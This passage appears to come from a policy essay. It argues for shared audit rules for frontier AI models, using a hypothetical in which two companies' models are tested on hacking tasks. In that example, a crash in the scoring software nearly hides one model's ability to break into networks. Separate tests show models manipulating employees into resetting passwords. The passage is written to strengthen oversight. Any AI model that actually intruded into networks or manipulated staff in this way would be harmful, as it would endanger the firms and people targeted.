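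The six companies in the White House accord have to hire auditors by the end of December. They could put the same short list of tests, records and questions into all six contracts before any law requires it. Otherwise, the reports they pay for in 2027 may not be comparable.

Suppose such a scheme exists, and Alder and Birch each submit a claim that their new model can't break into a small firm's network without human help. The institute gives both models the same 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and safeguards off, and specialists get the same budget to improve each model's performance. Under the shared rule, a model passes if it solves fewer than ten tasks. Alder's solves seven and Birch's solves eight, so both pass. The institute also runs a stored model, which solves five, as it did last year, so there is no sign that the test has become easier or harder.

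Two evaluators then read both files with the names removed. They agree about Alder's. In Birch's, one of them notices that on six tasks the test software crashed in every attempt after the model had got into the network, and the scoring program counted all six as failures. The shared rule requires the institute to rerun crashed attempts. On the rerun, Birch's model solves four of the six, which raises its total to 12, too high to pass. If Birch had hired its own evaluator to run its own test, it could easily have announced a pass.

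Birch can still ask to release the model with stronger safeguards, but the institute would test that as a separate claim. Readers of the two verdicts would know which company had met the original claim and by what margin.

Meanwhile, Alder's embedded evaluator runs a test outside the core and finds that the model can sometimes talk an employee into resetting a password, which gets it into one of 20 simulated firms. The institute tests Birch's model on the same 20 firms, and it gets into six. Alder has to withdraw its claim or fix the model, but nobody can conclude that Birch's model is safer just because Birch's evaluator never thought to try this.
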